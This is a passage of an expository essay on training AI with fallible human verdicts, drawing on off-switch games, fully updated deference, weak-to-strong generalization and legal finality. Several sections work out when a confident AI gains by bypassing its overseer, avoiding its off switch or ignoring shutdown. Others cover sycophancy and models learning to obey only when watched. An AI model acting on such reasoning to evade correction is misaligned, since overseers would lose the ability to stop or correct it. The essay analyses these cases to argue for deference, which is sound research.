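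They then studied real human errors in a dataset of database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected the mistakes they found in 372. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. The correction method did not reliably reduce this loss of accuracy.

### A judge that sees only the final screen

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) applied the corrected reward to an AI agent that performs computer tasks by clicking and typing. A second model, the overseer, received the instruction and a screenshot of the final screen, then classified the task as completed or not. The researchers wrote 7,560 tasks and reserved a third for measuring the overseer's error rates against known outcomes. They measured these rates separately for each operating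 system, then trained one agent per system and tested each agent on a public benchmark.

| Reward used in training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdicts | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Corrected verdicts produced higher success rates than raw ones on all three systems, by an average of 5.1 percentage points. When the researchers trained a single agent for all three, the advantage shrank to between 1.4 and 2.0 points.

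The reason the correction helped is unclear. With or without it, every approval within one operating system earned one fixed reward and every rejection another, so the agent learned nothing new about which of its approved attempts had really succeeded. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that rescaling rewards makes no difference in expectation, though it can affect the stability of training. Chance may also have contributed, since they report only one success rate for each setup.

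They also note that the overseer can mistake superficial visual signs for success. If an agent saves a document without its last page and the final screen shows only the first page, the overseer will probably approve it, and the corrected reward will then be the same as for a complete document. The error rates may also change as the agent improves.

### Adding a few trusted verdicts

If error rates are not enough, developers can occasionally use a better overseer. Egashira and colleagues tried this with the faulty checkers described in the last section, which approved any answer containing a certain word. When training used a perfect checker at every tenth step, accuracy no longer plateaued, although learning was slower than with a perfect checker at every step. When the word was "python", which did more harm, training needed a perfect checker at every second step to avoid a collapse.

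Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded word and combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then approved everything, so all the useful learning came from the steps with the perfect checker.

Trusted verdicts also help more on some problems than on others. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, models learned from their own majority answers, which can lead to collapse. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

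Another study in the review used a checking tool whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Giving approved answers extra weight in the vote improved on majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the same approvals to discard answers made the results worse. This is what one would expect if a verdict is weak evidence, which can shift a close vote but is a poor reason to ignore everything else.

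Gupta and Joshi found no method shown to handle three kinds of error at once: random errors, consistent errors and errors that models learn to exploit.

### Telling the model who is judging

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and tell the model about the reward's flaws. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. After training, they describe a stricter evaluator than any the model has encountered, hoping the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

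One experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A model with 7 billion parameters saw a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| User's answer | Reward if the model says "correct" | Reward if the model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
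| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and a label in the prompt gave its value. At test time, the label described an evaluator with no suggestibility. The researchers compared this method with training without labels and training with shuffled labels that no longer matched the rewards. They ran each version nine times with different random seeds.

| Training | False positives (accepting a wrong answer) | Accuracy |
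|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% ± 2.3 | 51.5% ± 2.8 |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% ± 5.0 | 48.4% ± 5.6 |
| Correct labels | 21.6% ± 15.8 | 73.8% ± 19.3 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations across the nine runs. They are large for the correct labels because the method worked in six runs and failed in three, where the model stayed as sycophantic as it was at the start. The average of 73.8% is therefore not typical of either group. In the six successful runs, the model was using the label, since it accepted more wrong answers when the label described a more suggestible evaluator.

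The reward table suggests caution in applying this result to unseen errors. When the user is wrong and s is below 1, the model gets a higher reward for saying so. Training therefore included many examples that rewarded honesty, and the correct labels identified them. The experiment shows that a model can learn this pattern and extend it to a stricter evaluator. Unseen errors are a harder case because no evaluator in training ever penalizes them.

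A second experiment comes closer to that case. Harris and colleagues trained a model on political articles, each labeled with its progressive or conservative slant, and then asked for articles under the label "UNBIASED". Another model judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the biased articles. The researchers call the result directional because the judge and the model that wrote the training articles belong to the same family.

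Developers could record in the label for each of the 1,000 answers that the labeler had two minutes and no law library. They could later ask the model for answers that would satisfy a lawyer with an afternoon to check them. If the model can predict what the lawyer would notice, it might stop inventing citations. But to correct errors that no lawyer would notice, the developers would have to describe a perfect evaluator, and the model might only simulate what people imagine such an evaluator would say.

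### When a student outgrows its teacher

A strong model may also correct some errors without any description of the overseer. In experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a strong model, the student, on labels from a weaker model, the teacher. The teacher stands in for a human overseeing a more capable AI. The researchers know the right answers, so they can measure whether the student becomes more accurate than the teacher.

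Harris and colleagues describe 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues in which student models avoided some of their teachers' errors but copied others. This may be because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. Suppose a teacher mislabels 20% of answers. If the mistakes are random, the truth is the simplest pattern in the labels, and a student that learns it will disagree with the teacher on exactly those 20%. If the teacher instead mislabels every answer that contains a false citation, the student can match the labels better by predicting the teacher's verdicts than by learning the truth, as with the human simulator in the last section. It will then learn the truth only if the truth is much easier to learn.

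This suggests making the truth easier for the student to learn. Burns and colleagues first trained the student on material related to the task but without the teacher's labels, which reliably improved its accuracy.

Theoretical work since 2025 has identified several ways for a student to do better. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved three results for simple statistical models:

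- A teacher may fit random quirks in its own training data, and a student that fits the teacher's labels less closely can smooth these out.
- A student can have built-in preferences among explanations that suit the task better than the teacher's.
- A student can learn from the teacher which easy features matter for the task, and supply the hard ones from its own earlier training.

The first mechanism removes random errors. The third is more hopeful for unseen errors, because the student contributes knowledge that the teacher lacks.

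A teacher may also rely on a feature that usually, but not always, indicates the right answer. For instance, if most answers with citations are sound, it may treat any citation as a sign of quality. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied cases where the exceptions form a small group in the teacher's training data or in the examples it labels. When the student failed to improve on the teacher, they retrained the student on only the examples where it was most confident. This brought consistent and substantial gains without anyone having to identify the exceptions. It probably works less well if the student is confident about the errors it has copied.

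In one of Zhu and Kang's tests, the student already shared the teacher's mistakes, because every reference answer was a mistake the student had made earlier. The student earned 149% more reward than with correct references, because it already tended to give these answers. Its outputs became less varied, and when it had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. Real labels are rarely all wrong, but a model that judges its own successor may well share many of the successor's mistakes.

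Training a model to outperform human overseers may be harder than training it to outperform weak-model overseers, because language models have already learned so much about what people believe that they can easily predict and copy human mistakes.

### Feedback that stays open to reinterpretation

Each of these methods depends on something that could be wrong, such as an error rate, a description of the evaluator or a trusted label. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed an approach he calls "learning normativity", in which an AI system treats no feedback as final, including feedback about how to interpret feedback. Children learn language in a somewhat similar way, picking up correct usage from adults who make mistakes and cannot state all the rules.

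In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski presents the proposal partly as a way to recover from human error. He wants people to be able to express uncertainty when they give feedback. That alone would not help with unseen errors, because a labeler may be sure that a false citation is real. He therefore also wants the system to be able to reinterpret feedback. If it learned that the labeler cannot check citations in two minutes, it could stop treating her past approvals as evidence that the citations were real.

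People should also be able to criticize how the system reached a conclusion, even if they can't point to a bad result. For example, they could tell it that a labeler's approval doesn't make an answer correct, which would rule out the definitional reading for factual questions.

One objection is that the levels never end. A verdict on an answer may be wrong, so the system needs an estimate of how reliable verdicts are. That estimate may also be wrong, so the system needs a way to evaluate how it learns about reliability, and so on. People cannot give feedback on infinitely many levels. Demski accepts this and adds that great uncertainty at the higher levels would make learning at the lower ones almost impossible.

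Demski replies that the levels should share what they learn. If the system learns that people overrate confident answers, it should also give less weight to confident advice about how to interpret feedback. A few corrections could then improve every level. He rejects the simpler solution of a separate top level that supervises the rest, because nobody could correct its mistakes.

Nobody has built such a system. Demski sketched a design that repeats the process until adding another level makes no difference, but it permanently fixed the effect of each piece of feedback, so the system couldn't reinterpret feedback as he wanted. He also concedes that it is unclear how the system should update its beliefs. Its hypotheses would evaluate themselves and one another, so a single observation could change its confidence in a hypothesis both directly and through what other hypotheses imply about it.

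Sharing lessons between levels would also spread the mistaken ones. If the system wrongly classified a careful labeler as careless, it could dismiss her correct rejections along with her mistakes. It would still need a reason from outside her verdicts to doubt her approvals of false citations.

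## Why a fallible verdict may still have to bind

An AI system that treats verdicts as evidence can conclude that a verdict is wrong and disregard it. Developers want this when a labeler has approved a citation that the system knows is false. But it is dangerous when an overseer orders the system to stop and the system is mistakenly confident that it should continue.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyzed this conflict with a simple model. A robot wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0 to the person.

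Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +1 to her with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Acting immediately is then worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7

If she always recognizes a bad action and stops it, waiting is worth more:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because the robot learns something about the action from her decision. If lightning switched the robot off 10% of the time, regardless of what it was about to do, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

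Now suppose she makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, whether the action is good or bad:

0.9 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−2) = 0.68

This is slightly less than 0.7, so a robot that wants only to serve her has a reason to bypass her. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable she has to be:

| Overseer's error rate | Confidence above which the robot prefers to act |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% |
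| 5% | 97.4% |
| 10% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 88.9% |

Of the 0.22 points lost to her mistakes, 0.18 come from wrongful rejections and 0.04 from wrongful approvals. If she made only wrongful approvals, the robot would never gain by bypassing her, because even if she approved everything, waiting would be worth 0.7, the same as acting. The labeler in the example of 1,000 answers never rejects a sound answer, so a robot would have no reason to ignore her, but she would let a third of the bad actions through.

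For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

advantage of waiting = σ² × h − |μ| × c

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and the variance σ² measures its uncertainty. The number h measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is unsure and she is a good judge. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

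Deference isn't always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch. Developers also can't solve the problem by making a robot extremely unsure of everything, because it would then choose badly. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

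The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, in which an AI and a person share the goal of satisfying her preferences, but only she knows them, so the AI has to learn them from her behavior. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, also from 2025, as the first scalable method for solving such games. AssistanceZero gave effective help in the building game Minecraft, in a setting with more than 10^400 possible goals.

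### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the action only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. If the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, consult those sources and decide for itself.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. (Arbital was a website that explained ideas in AI alignment.) Suppose the robot in the example could study the person's past choices and learn with 99% accuracy whether the action is good. Avoiding the switch, studying her and then deciding would be worth

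0.9 × 0.99 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 × (−2) = 0.889

This is nearly as good as deferring to a perfect overseer and much better than the 0.68 from deferring to one who errs 20% of the time. Once the robot has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. If it expects to reach that point, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The robot defers only because it thinks people's choices reflect what is good for them, and if they do, it can learn what people want by watching them. If developers made the robot believe that it couldn't learn this way, they would undermine its reason to defer. Uncertainty that no observation could remove doesn't help either, because, as Arbital points out, the robot would act on the average of the remaining possibilities.

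An AI can finish learning what people want and still be wrong. This weakens the argument that an AI that had really learned what people want would do no harm by ignoring their mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. It is unsure about the color, so it has a reason to ask people about that, but not about whether they want paperclips.

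Shared errors make this problem likely in preference training. If an AI took the overseers' verdicts at face value, more verdicts would bring its estimate closer to r* + b, the true quality plus the overseers' shared bias, and make it more confident in that estimate.

### When the confidence is the mistake

The calculation that favored acting used the robot's own estimate that the action was good with probability 0.9. Suppose that when the robot is 90% confident, it is right only 70% of the time. Acting is then worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, while waiting for the same fallible overseer is worth 0.56 − 0.12 = 0.44.

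| How often the robot is right when 90% confident | Acting | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.44 |

A rule that the robot must always wait loses 0.02 points if the robot's confidence is justified and gains 0.34 if it is not. So the rule is worth having if there is more than a 1 in 18 chance that the robot is overconfident in this way.

A robot that took this chance into account would lower its confidence below 88.9% and wait, even without a rule requiring it to. A robot that doesn't take it into account is dangerous, because it will calculate that it should act. Developers therefore need deference that does not depend on the robot's own calculation.

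Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming mistake can remove an AI's reason to obey. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for the assistance-game approach. In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is always worth 1. The AI has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. A faulty AI values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it chooses that action whatever the person tells it. This causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected result by 2.5 points.

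A shutdown button doesn't help if the AI decides for itself whether to obey. To the faulty AI, an order to shut down is only information about whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, and both are better than shutting down. Carey then considers an AI with a built-in rule to obey the order. The person asks for the safe action and then orders a shutdown. A working AI follows the first instruction and earns 1 point, while a faulty one ignores it but obeys the second and earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

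Carey concludes that a shutdown command should work even if most of the AI's reasoning is faulty, for instance by depending only on one small component that the developers have verified. His examples show that this is hard. If the faulty AI can avoid situations where the command works, it will. If the developers reward it for shutting down, it may shut down when nothing is wrong.

Nobody knows how reliably training can produce this kind of obedience. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an influential argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that training could make accepting correction a stable trait. Others fear that an AI might learn to protect its goals from correction. The paper finds no result that settles the question.

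### Judgments that bind even if they are wrong

Courts deal with a similar problem, because the losing side in a lawsuit is often confident that the judge was wrong. If that confidence were a reason to ignore the judgment, lawsuits would resolve few disputes. Finality is the rule that a judgment binds after a certain point even if it was mistaken.

American courts enforce finality between the parties through two doctrines. Claim preclusion (res judicata) prevents someone from bringing the same claim again. Issue preclusion (collateral estoppel) prevents someone from reopening a particular question that a court has already decided, if that decision was necessary to the first judgment (U.S. Supreme Court, *Allen v. McCurry*, 1980).

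Suppose a homeowner sues a builder over a leaking roof and loses because the court finds that they never had a contract. Claim preclusion stops her from suing over the roof again, even with a new argument that she could have made the first time. If she later sues over the windows under the same alleged contract, that is a different claim, but issue preclusion stops her from arguing that the contract exists.

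Open Casebook's *Former Adjudication*, a teaching text, lists the conditions for claim preclusion. The first judgment must be final, valid and "on the merits", and the second case must involve the same claim and the same parties (or people closely connected to them in law). A person is also entitled to one "full and fair" chance to argue her side. A judgment that meets these conditions may bind despite a serious error. The text quotes an 1876 decision under which a judgment on a written promise to pay remains conclusive even if someone later alleges that the document was forged.

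In *Federated Department Stores, Inc. v. Moitie* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court applied claim preclusion to a judgment that rested on a legal mistake. In 1976 the federal government accused several department store owners of fixing the price of women's clothing in northern California, and shoppers filed seven lawsuits of their own. A federal trial court dismissed all seven because it thought shoppers had not suffered the kind of injury the law required. The plaintiffs in five of the cases appealed. The lawyer for the other two, Moitie and Brown, filed new lawsuits in state court instead.

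In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that shoppers can suffer that kind of injury. The five groups that had appealed were able to resume their cases. The appeals court thought that "simple justice" required the same for Brown, whose new lawsuit was still active, but the Supreme Court held that a final judgment binds the parties even if it "may have been wrong" or rested on a principle that the courts later rejected. Brown's side had deliberately chosen not to appeal, so the earlier judgment still bound it.

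The Court relied partly on *Reed v. Allen*, a 1932 case about property left in a will. One man won a judgment for the rents from the property and then used it to win a second judgment for the property itself. His opponent appealed only the first judgment, won, and received the rents, but the first man kept the property under the unappealed second judgment.

Justice Blackmun agreed with the result in *Moitie* but wanted to leave room for cases in which finality must give way to justice. He quoted Justice Cardozo, who had dissented in the 1932 case and objected to procedures that obstruct justice without a clear need. Neither justice denied that a wrong judgment can bind, just as a goal counts when Hart's scorer awards it by mistake, but they disagreed with their colleagues about how often wrong judgments should bind.

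### "Infallible only because we are final"

A wrong judgment in a criminal case can lead to someone's death. The Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen* (2020) recounts the Supreme Court case that produced the best-known remark about finality. Courts in North Carolina had sentenced four Black men to death for rape or murder. The men argued that officials had kept Black people off the juries, and one, Clyde Brown, said the police had beaten a confession out of him. After their state appeals failed, the men asked federal courts for a writ of habeas corpus, an order that lets a prisoner challenge the legal basis of his detention.

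Habeas corpus is a partial exception to finality because it lets a federal court reconsider questions that a state court has already decided. In 1953 the Supreme Court confirmed that federal judges could do this for questions of federal law. But it ruled six to three against the four men, two of whom had lost their state appeal because their lawyers delivered a document one day late. North Carolina executed all four within months.

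Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but thought federal courts were reopening too many state convictions. Higher courts often reverse lower ones because judges have different outlooks, he said, so a reversal doesn't prove that the second decision is better. He thought a court above the Supreme Court would reverse many of its decisions too. The Court has the last word even though it can err, he argued, and "we are infallible only because we are final." His argument was almost the opposite of the definitional reading, in which the Court's decisions are right because nobody can overrule them, although the remark sounds like a defense of that reading when taken alone.

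He also warned that many worthless petitions could bury the few good ones, because a judge who must search through them all may decide that the good ones aren't worth finding. AI developers have a similar concern. A team that rechecks every verdict may spend most of its time confirming good ones, and a second labeler who disagrees with the first isn't necessarily right.

The law professor Paul Bator gave a fuller defense of finality in a 1963 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. He argued that no court can be completely certain it has found the truth, including one that reviews another court's work. If the mere possibility of error justified another hearing, hearings would never end, and they would use up time and money that other cases need. Judges might take less care if someone else would always make the final decision, and prisoners might find it harder to accept their punishment and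 reform. *Preclusion and Criminal Judgment* (2016) summarizes Bator's position as opposing a second hearing for claims that had already received a "full and fair" process. Bator gave no general definition of "full and fair", which left open much of the practical question of when to allow a second hearing.

Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, shared many of these concerns but thought that Bator's approach paid too little attention to whether the prisoner was guilty. In *Is Innocence Irrelevant?* (1970), he proposed that a prisoner who claims that his constitutional rights were violated should usually also have to show a fair probability that he is innocent. That is, he would have to show that a judge or jury who saw all the evidence, including any that emerged after the trial, would probably have had a reasonable doubt. Friendly made exceptions for trials with very basic failures, such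 as the lack of a lawyer.

Friendly's proposal would have reduced the number of reopened cases and wouldn't have given a new hearing to a prisoner who claimed only that he was innocent. But it would have directed the courts' limited attention to the cases where an error was most likely to have harmed an innocent person. Under Bator's approach, someone reviewing a label would check whether the labeler had suitable instructions, enough time and the necessary documents. Under Friendly's, the reviewer would also check whether there is reason to think the answer she approved is false. A reviewer who made only the first check would miss a false citation that a well-equipped labeler overlooked.

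### Following a directive without believing it

Bator's reasons explain why a legal system might want finality, but not why someone who is sure a decision is wrong should follow it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz addressed this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) with the example of two people who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute. The arbitrator should base his decision on the reasons that apply to them, such as what they agreed and who broke the agreement. Once he has decided, they should act on his decision instead of weighing those reasons again. If each of them obeyed only when he thought the arbitrator was right, their dispute would remain unsettled.

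Raz held that an authority is normally justified if people do better by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. This can be true even if some of the directives are mistaken. If someone who is right 70% of the time follows an adviser who is right 90% of the time, he will sometimes follow bad advice. But if he follows the advice only when he agrees with it, he is still relying on his own judgment and gains nothing.

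Raz also distinguished large mistakes from clear ones. If someone adds up thirty whole numbers and gets a fraction, the mistake may be tiny, but anyone can see it immediately. A total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until someone repeats the calculation. Raz left open whether a clear mistake releases people from a directive. If it does, they can still benefit from the authority, because they can notice a clear mistake without redoing the authority's work. Unseen errors can be large, but they are not clear to the overseer.

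Raz's account does not always favor human overseers. In the off-switch game, a robot whose 90% confidence is justified does slightly better by acting than by deferring to a person who errs 20% of the time. On Raz's usual test, that person has no authority over the robot, and as AI systems become more capable, they will outperform their overseers more often. The case for obedience must then rest on other grounds, mainly that people can't yet tell which systems' confidence is justified.

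Raz's arbitrator settles what the two people must do, but they can still think he was wrong and say so. An AI can also follow a verdict while disagreeing with it. Suppose an agent plans to delete 400 files that it believes are duplicates, and an overseer tells it not to. The agent can leave the files alone and report that it still thinks they are duplicates, so that someone can check later.

This works only if training penalizes the agent for deleting the files but not for reporting that it disagrees. The penalty for deletion teaches it to obey. If it also loses reward for disagreeing, it becomes a human simulator that learns to say it agrees, and the overseer loses a warning that she might have been wrong.

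Developers can make a similar distinction in their records. A company can let a labeler's approval settle whether it uses an answer today, but it needs a separate justification for recording the answer as correct and training future models to imitate it.

A binding verdict also does less harm if people can undo its effects. If the overseer wrongly blocks the deletion of the duplicates, the agent can delete them tomorrow, but if she wrongly approves it, the files may be gone for good. Orders to stop are therefore usually safer to make binding than orders to proceed. One exception is an order that interrupts an AI while it is directing an ambulance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for such cases by defining the required behavior relative to particular circumstances. Someone still has to choose those circumstances, and an AI that could decide for itself whether they applied could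 get around the rule.

### What developers say about the final say

Leading developers already ask their models to accept human control, for somewhat different reasons. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct, retrain or shut down its models. Its main reason, which is close to Carey's argument, is that training is imperfect, so a version of Claude could have mistaken values without knowing it. Claude may object and may refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, but should not resist through deception or sabotage.

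The constitution does not require Claude to accept Anthropic's view of what is true or good, but if people disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. The constitution bases this on the company's legal and social responsibility for Claude, not on any special wisdom. It accepts that Claude might be right in a particular case and have good reason to be confident. But people would not have the same evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they do have.

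OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, relies more on rank. Its chain of command puts OpenAI's own rules above instructions from developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above those from users. It also tells models not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown. A user's instruction can therefore bind the model even if it is unwise, as long as nothing higher in the chain conflicts with it.

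Neither document treats an individual labeler as the final authority. Her verdict counts because the company chose to use it, and the company can discard it. The documents also have less public authority than law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies often choose such principles without enough openness or public input. Laws in a democracy ideally come from institutions that the public can observe and hold accountable. A company can have a good safety reason to keep control of its model, but that reason doesn't make the company's judgments about harm or offensiveness legitimate for everyone else.

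### Where the comparison with courts fails

A court judgment normally binds only the parties, who had a chance to be heard. In 2008 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected "virtual representation", a theory that would have bound people to the result of someone else's lawsuit because that person had in effect represented them (SCOTUSblog, *Taylor v. Sturgell*). Preference training routinely does something similar, since a few labelers' verdicts shape the answers given to millions of people who have no chance to be heard.

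A verdict in training also affects much more than the case it decides. Jackson thought that the Supreme Court's refusal to hear an appeal should affect the parties but set no precedent for other cases. A reward model can't easily separate these two effects, because its purpose is to apply old verdicts to new outputs. If a labeler approves one false citation, the reward model may learn to favor citations in general. By contrast, *Moitie* left Brown with a bad result but did not lead other courts to repeat the original mistake.

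The main justification for holding Brown to the judgment is that Brown's side knew about the dismissal and could have appealed, but chose not to. That justification doesn't apply to an unseen error either, because people can't make that choice when they don't know there is anything to appeal.

Finality also matters less for a dataset than for a lawsuit. After a judgment, people may sell a house, pay a debt or stop worrying, and reopening the case would upset those plans. People don't make such plans around an answer in a training set. Developers still need stable data to train on and can't recheck everything, but these are reasons to limit the work and disruption that corrections cause, rather than to refuse corrections.

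Finally, courts can fine or jail people who disobey, so they don't need the losing side to agree, or even to value obedience. An AI's obedience, however, depends partly on training that uses fallible verdicts. If overseers fail to notice small acts of disobedience, they will approve them, and the model may learn to obey only when someone is likely to notice.

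## When a second verdict should replace the first

The losing side can usually appeal a judgment before it becomes final, and a second judge then reviews the verdict, normally on the material the first judge had. AI developers do something similar when they ask a reviewer to check a labeler's verdicts, and they need a rule for when the two disagree. Appeals courts don't use the simplest rule, that the reviewer always wins, partly because, as Justice Jackson pointed out, a reversal doesn't prove that the second decision is better.

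### How appeals courts limit themselves

A standard of review is a rule for how wrong an earlier verdict must appear before a reviewer may replace it. In American federal courts, the standard depends on the kind of question the trial judge decided.

Appeals courts decide questions of law afresh, or "de novo". If one trial judge thinks a statute covers electric scooters and another thinks it doesn't, the same ride could be legal before one and illegal before the other. Fresh review keeps the law uniform because the appeals court's answer also governs later cases.

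Trial judges have much more protection on questions of fact. Under *Rule 52* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (2010), an appeals court may set aside a judge's finding of fact only if it is "clearly erroneous". The Supreme Court explained in 1948 that the appeals judges must be firmly convinced, after considering all the evidence, that the trial judge made a mistake. They may not set a finding aside just because they would have decided differently. In 1956, appeals judge Lemmon called the phrase "clearly erroneous" "strong almost to the point of vehemence". Calleros notes in *Title VII and Rule 52(a)* that appeals courts seldom reverse such findings.

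The usual reason for this deference is that the trial judge watched the witnesses. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1949 that findings about motive and intent depend especially on which witnesses the judge believed. That reason doesn't apply when all the evidence is on paper, and some appeals courts reviewed findings in those cases more freely until 1985, when the committee responsible for the rule ended the practice. The committee argued that having one court find the facts saves work and makes judgments more stable, while closer review would encourage appeals and weaken respect for trial courts.

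Some decisions, such as whether to give a lawyer another week to prepare, have no single right answer. Appeals courts reverse them only for "abuse of discretion", which roughly means that no reasonable judge would have made the same choice. This standard protects the trial judge's freedom to run the trial.

Even a proven mistake may not change the result. Under *Rule 61 Harmless Error*, courts must disregard errors that don't affect anyone's "substantial rights". If a judge wrongly admits a letter, but five reliable witnesses said the same thing, a new trial would probably reach the same result. The rule keeps courts from repeating trials over mistakes that made no difference.

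Appeals judges normally consider only the trial record, which contains the documents, the exhibits and a transcript of what people said. This limit protects each side's chance to answer the evidence against it and stops the appeal from becoming a second trial.

Some errors survive an appeal because the judges are limited to the record. Suppose a witness gives a false date for a meeting and nobody questions it. The transcript then contains a consistent story, and the appeals judges can follow every rule and still uphold a false finding. The law has separate procedures for evidence that appears later.

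A reviewer who sees only what the labeler saw is in the same position. Without a law library, she can't discover that an answer misstates a court decision it cites. Her approval shows only that the answer also looks right to a second person who can't check it.

### Counting the errors a reviewer adds

In the example of 1,000 answers, the labeler approved 800, of which 100 were faulty. Suppose a reviewer rechecks all 800 and her verdict replaces the labeler's whenever they disagree. She corrects some wrongful approvals but also wrongly rejects some sound answers.

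| Reviewer | Wrongful approvals left | Wrongful rejections added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Catches 60% of faulty answers, condemns 5% of sound ones | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Catches 60%, condemns 10% | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Catches 10%, condemns 5% | 90 | 35 | 125 |

The reviewer who rejects 10% of the sound answers catches most of the errors but makes the dataset worse, because sound answers outnumber faulty ones seven to one. The reviewer in the last row shares most of the labeler's blind spot and makes the dataset even worse, although she disagrees with the labeler least often.

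For the general condition, let p be the share of the labeler's verdicts that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct verdicts that she wrongly reverses. Review reduces the number of errors if

p × c > (1 − p) × f

or, equivalently, if

c / f > (1 − p) / p

Here p is 12.5%, so the right-hand side is 7. The reviewer must be more than seven times as likely to condemn a faulty answer as to condemn a sound one. The ratios for the three reviewers in the table are 12, 6 and 2. If the labeler were wrong only 2% of the time, the required ratio would be 49. The more accurate the original verdicts are, the better a reviewer must be to improve on them.

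The condition treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a wrongful approval does three times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the required ratio falls from 7 to 7/3, or about 2.3, so the reviewer with a ratio of 6 helps. Developers may have good reason to weight the errors this way, since predictable wrongful approvals did much more damage than wrongful rejections in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Even with this weighting, the reviewer who shares the blind spot does more harm than good.

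A stricter standard of review can make a harmful reviewer useful. The reviewer with a ratio of 6 makes 130 reversals, 60 of them correct. Suppose she is firmly convinced in 50 of the 60 correct reversals but only 14 of the 70 mistaken ones. If the developers reverse only when she is firmly convinced, 50 wrongful approvals remain and she adds 14 wrongful rejections, for a total of 64 errors instead of 110. They lose 10 correct reversals but avoid 56 mistaken ones. This arithmetic supports a "clearly erroneous" rule only if the reviewer tends to be more confident when she is right.

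Developers can also choose which verdicts to review. In an earlier version of the example, 200 of the approved answers cited a court decision, and all 100 faulty answers were among them. If the same reviewer checks only those 200, and her verdict replaces the first whenever they disagree, she leaves 40 wrongful approvals and adds 10 wrongful rejections, or 50 errors in total. The other 60 wrongful rejections came from reviewing the answers that cited no court decision, none of which were faulty. To choose those 200 answers, the developers would first have to learn that the errors were in the citations.

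### Reviewers with the same bias

*JABER* studies these choices for a sequence of reviews. After a first judge labels an item, a developer can ask another judge whether the label is right, obtain a new label, send the item to a stronger judge, or stop. The model of a judge who checks an existing label resembles the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(judge supports the label) = σ(±w + d)

Here w measures how well the judge can tell correct labels from wrong ones. It is added if the label is correct and subtracted if it is wrong. The judge's bias toward the label is d, which could arise, for example, because the chosen answer is longer. With w = 1 and no bias, the judge supports a correct label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time. If the bias rises to 2 and w stays at 1, she supports a wrong label 73% of the time.

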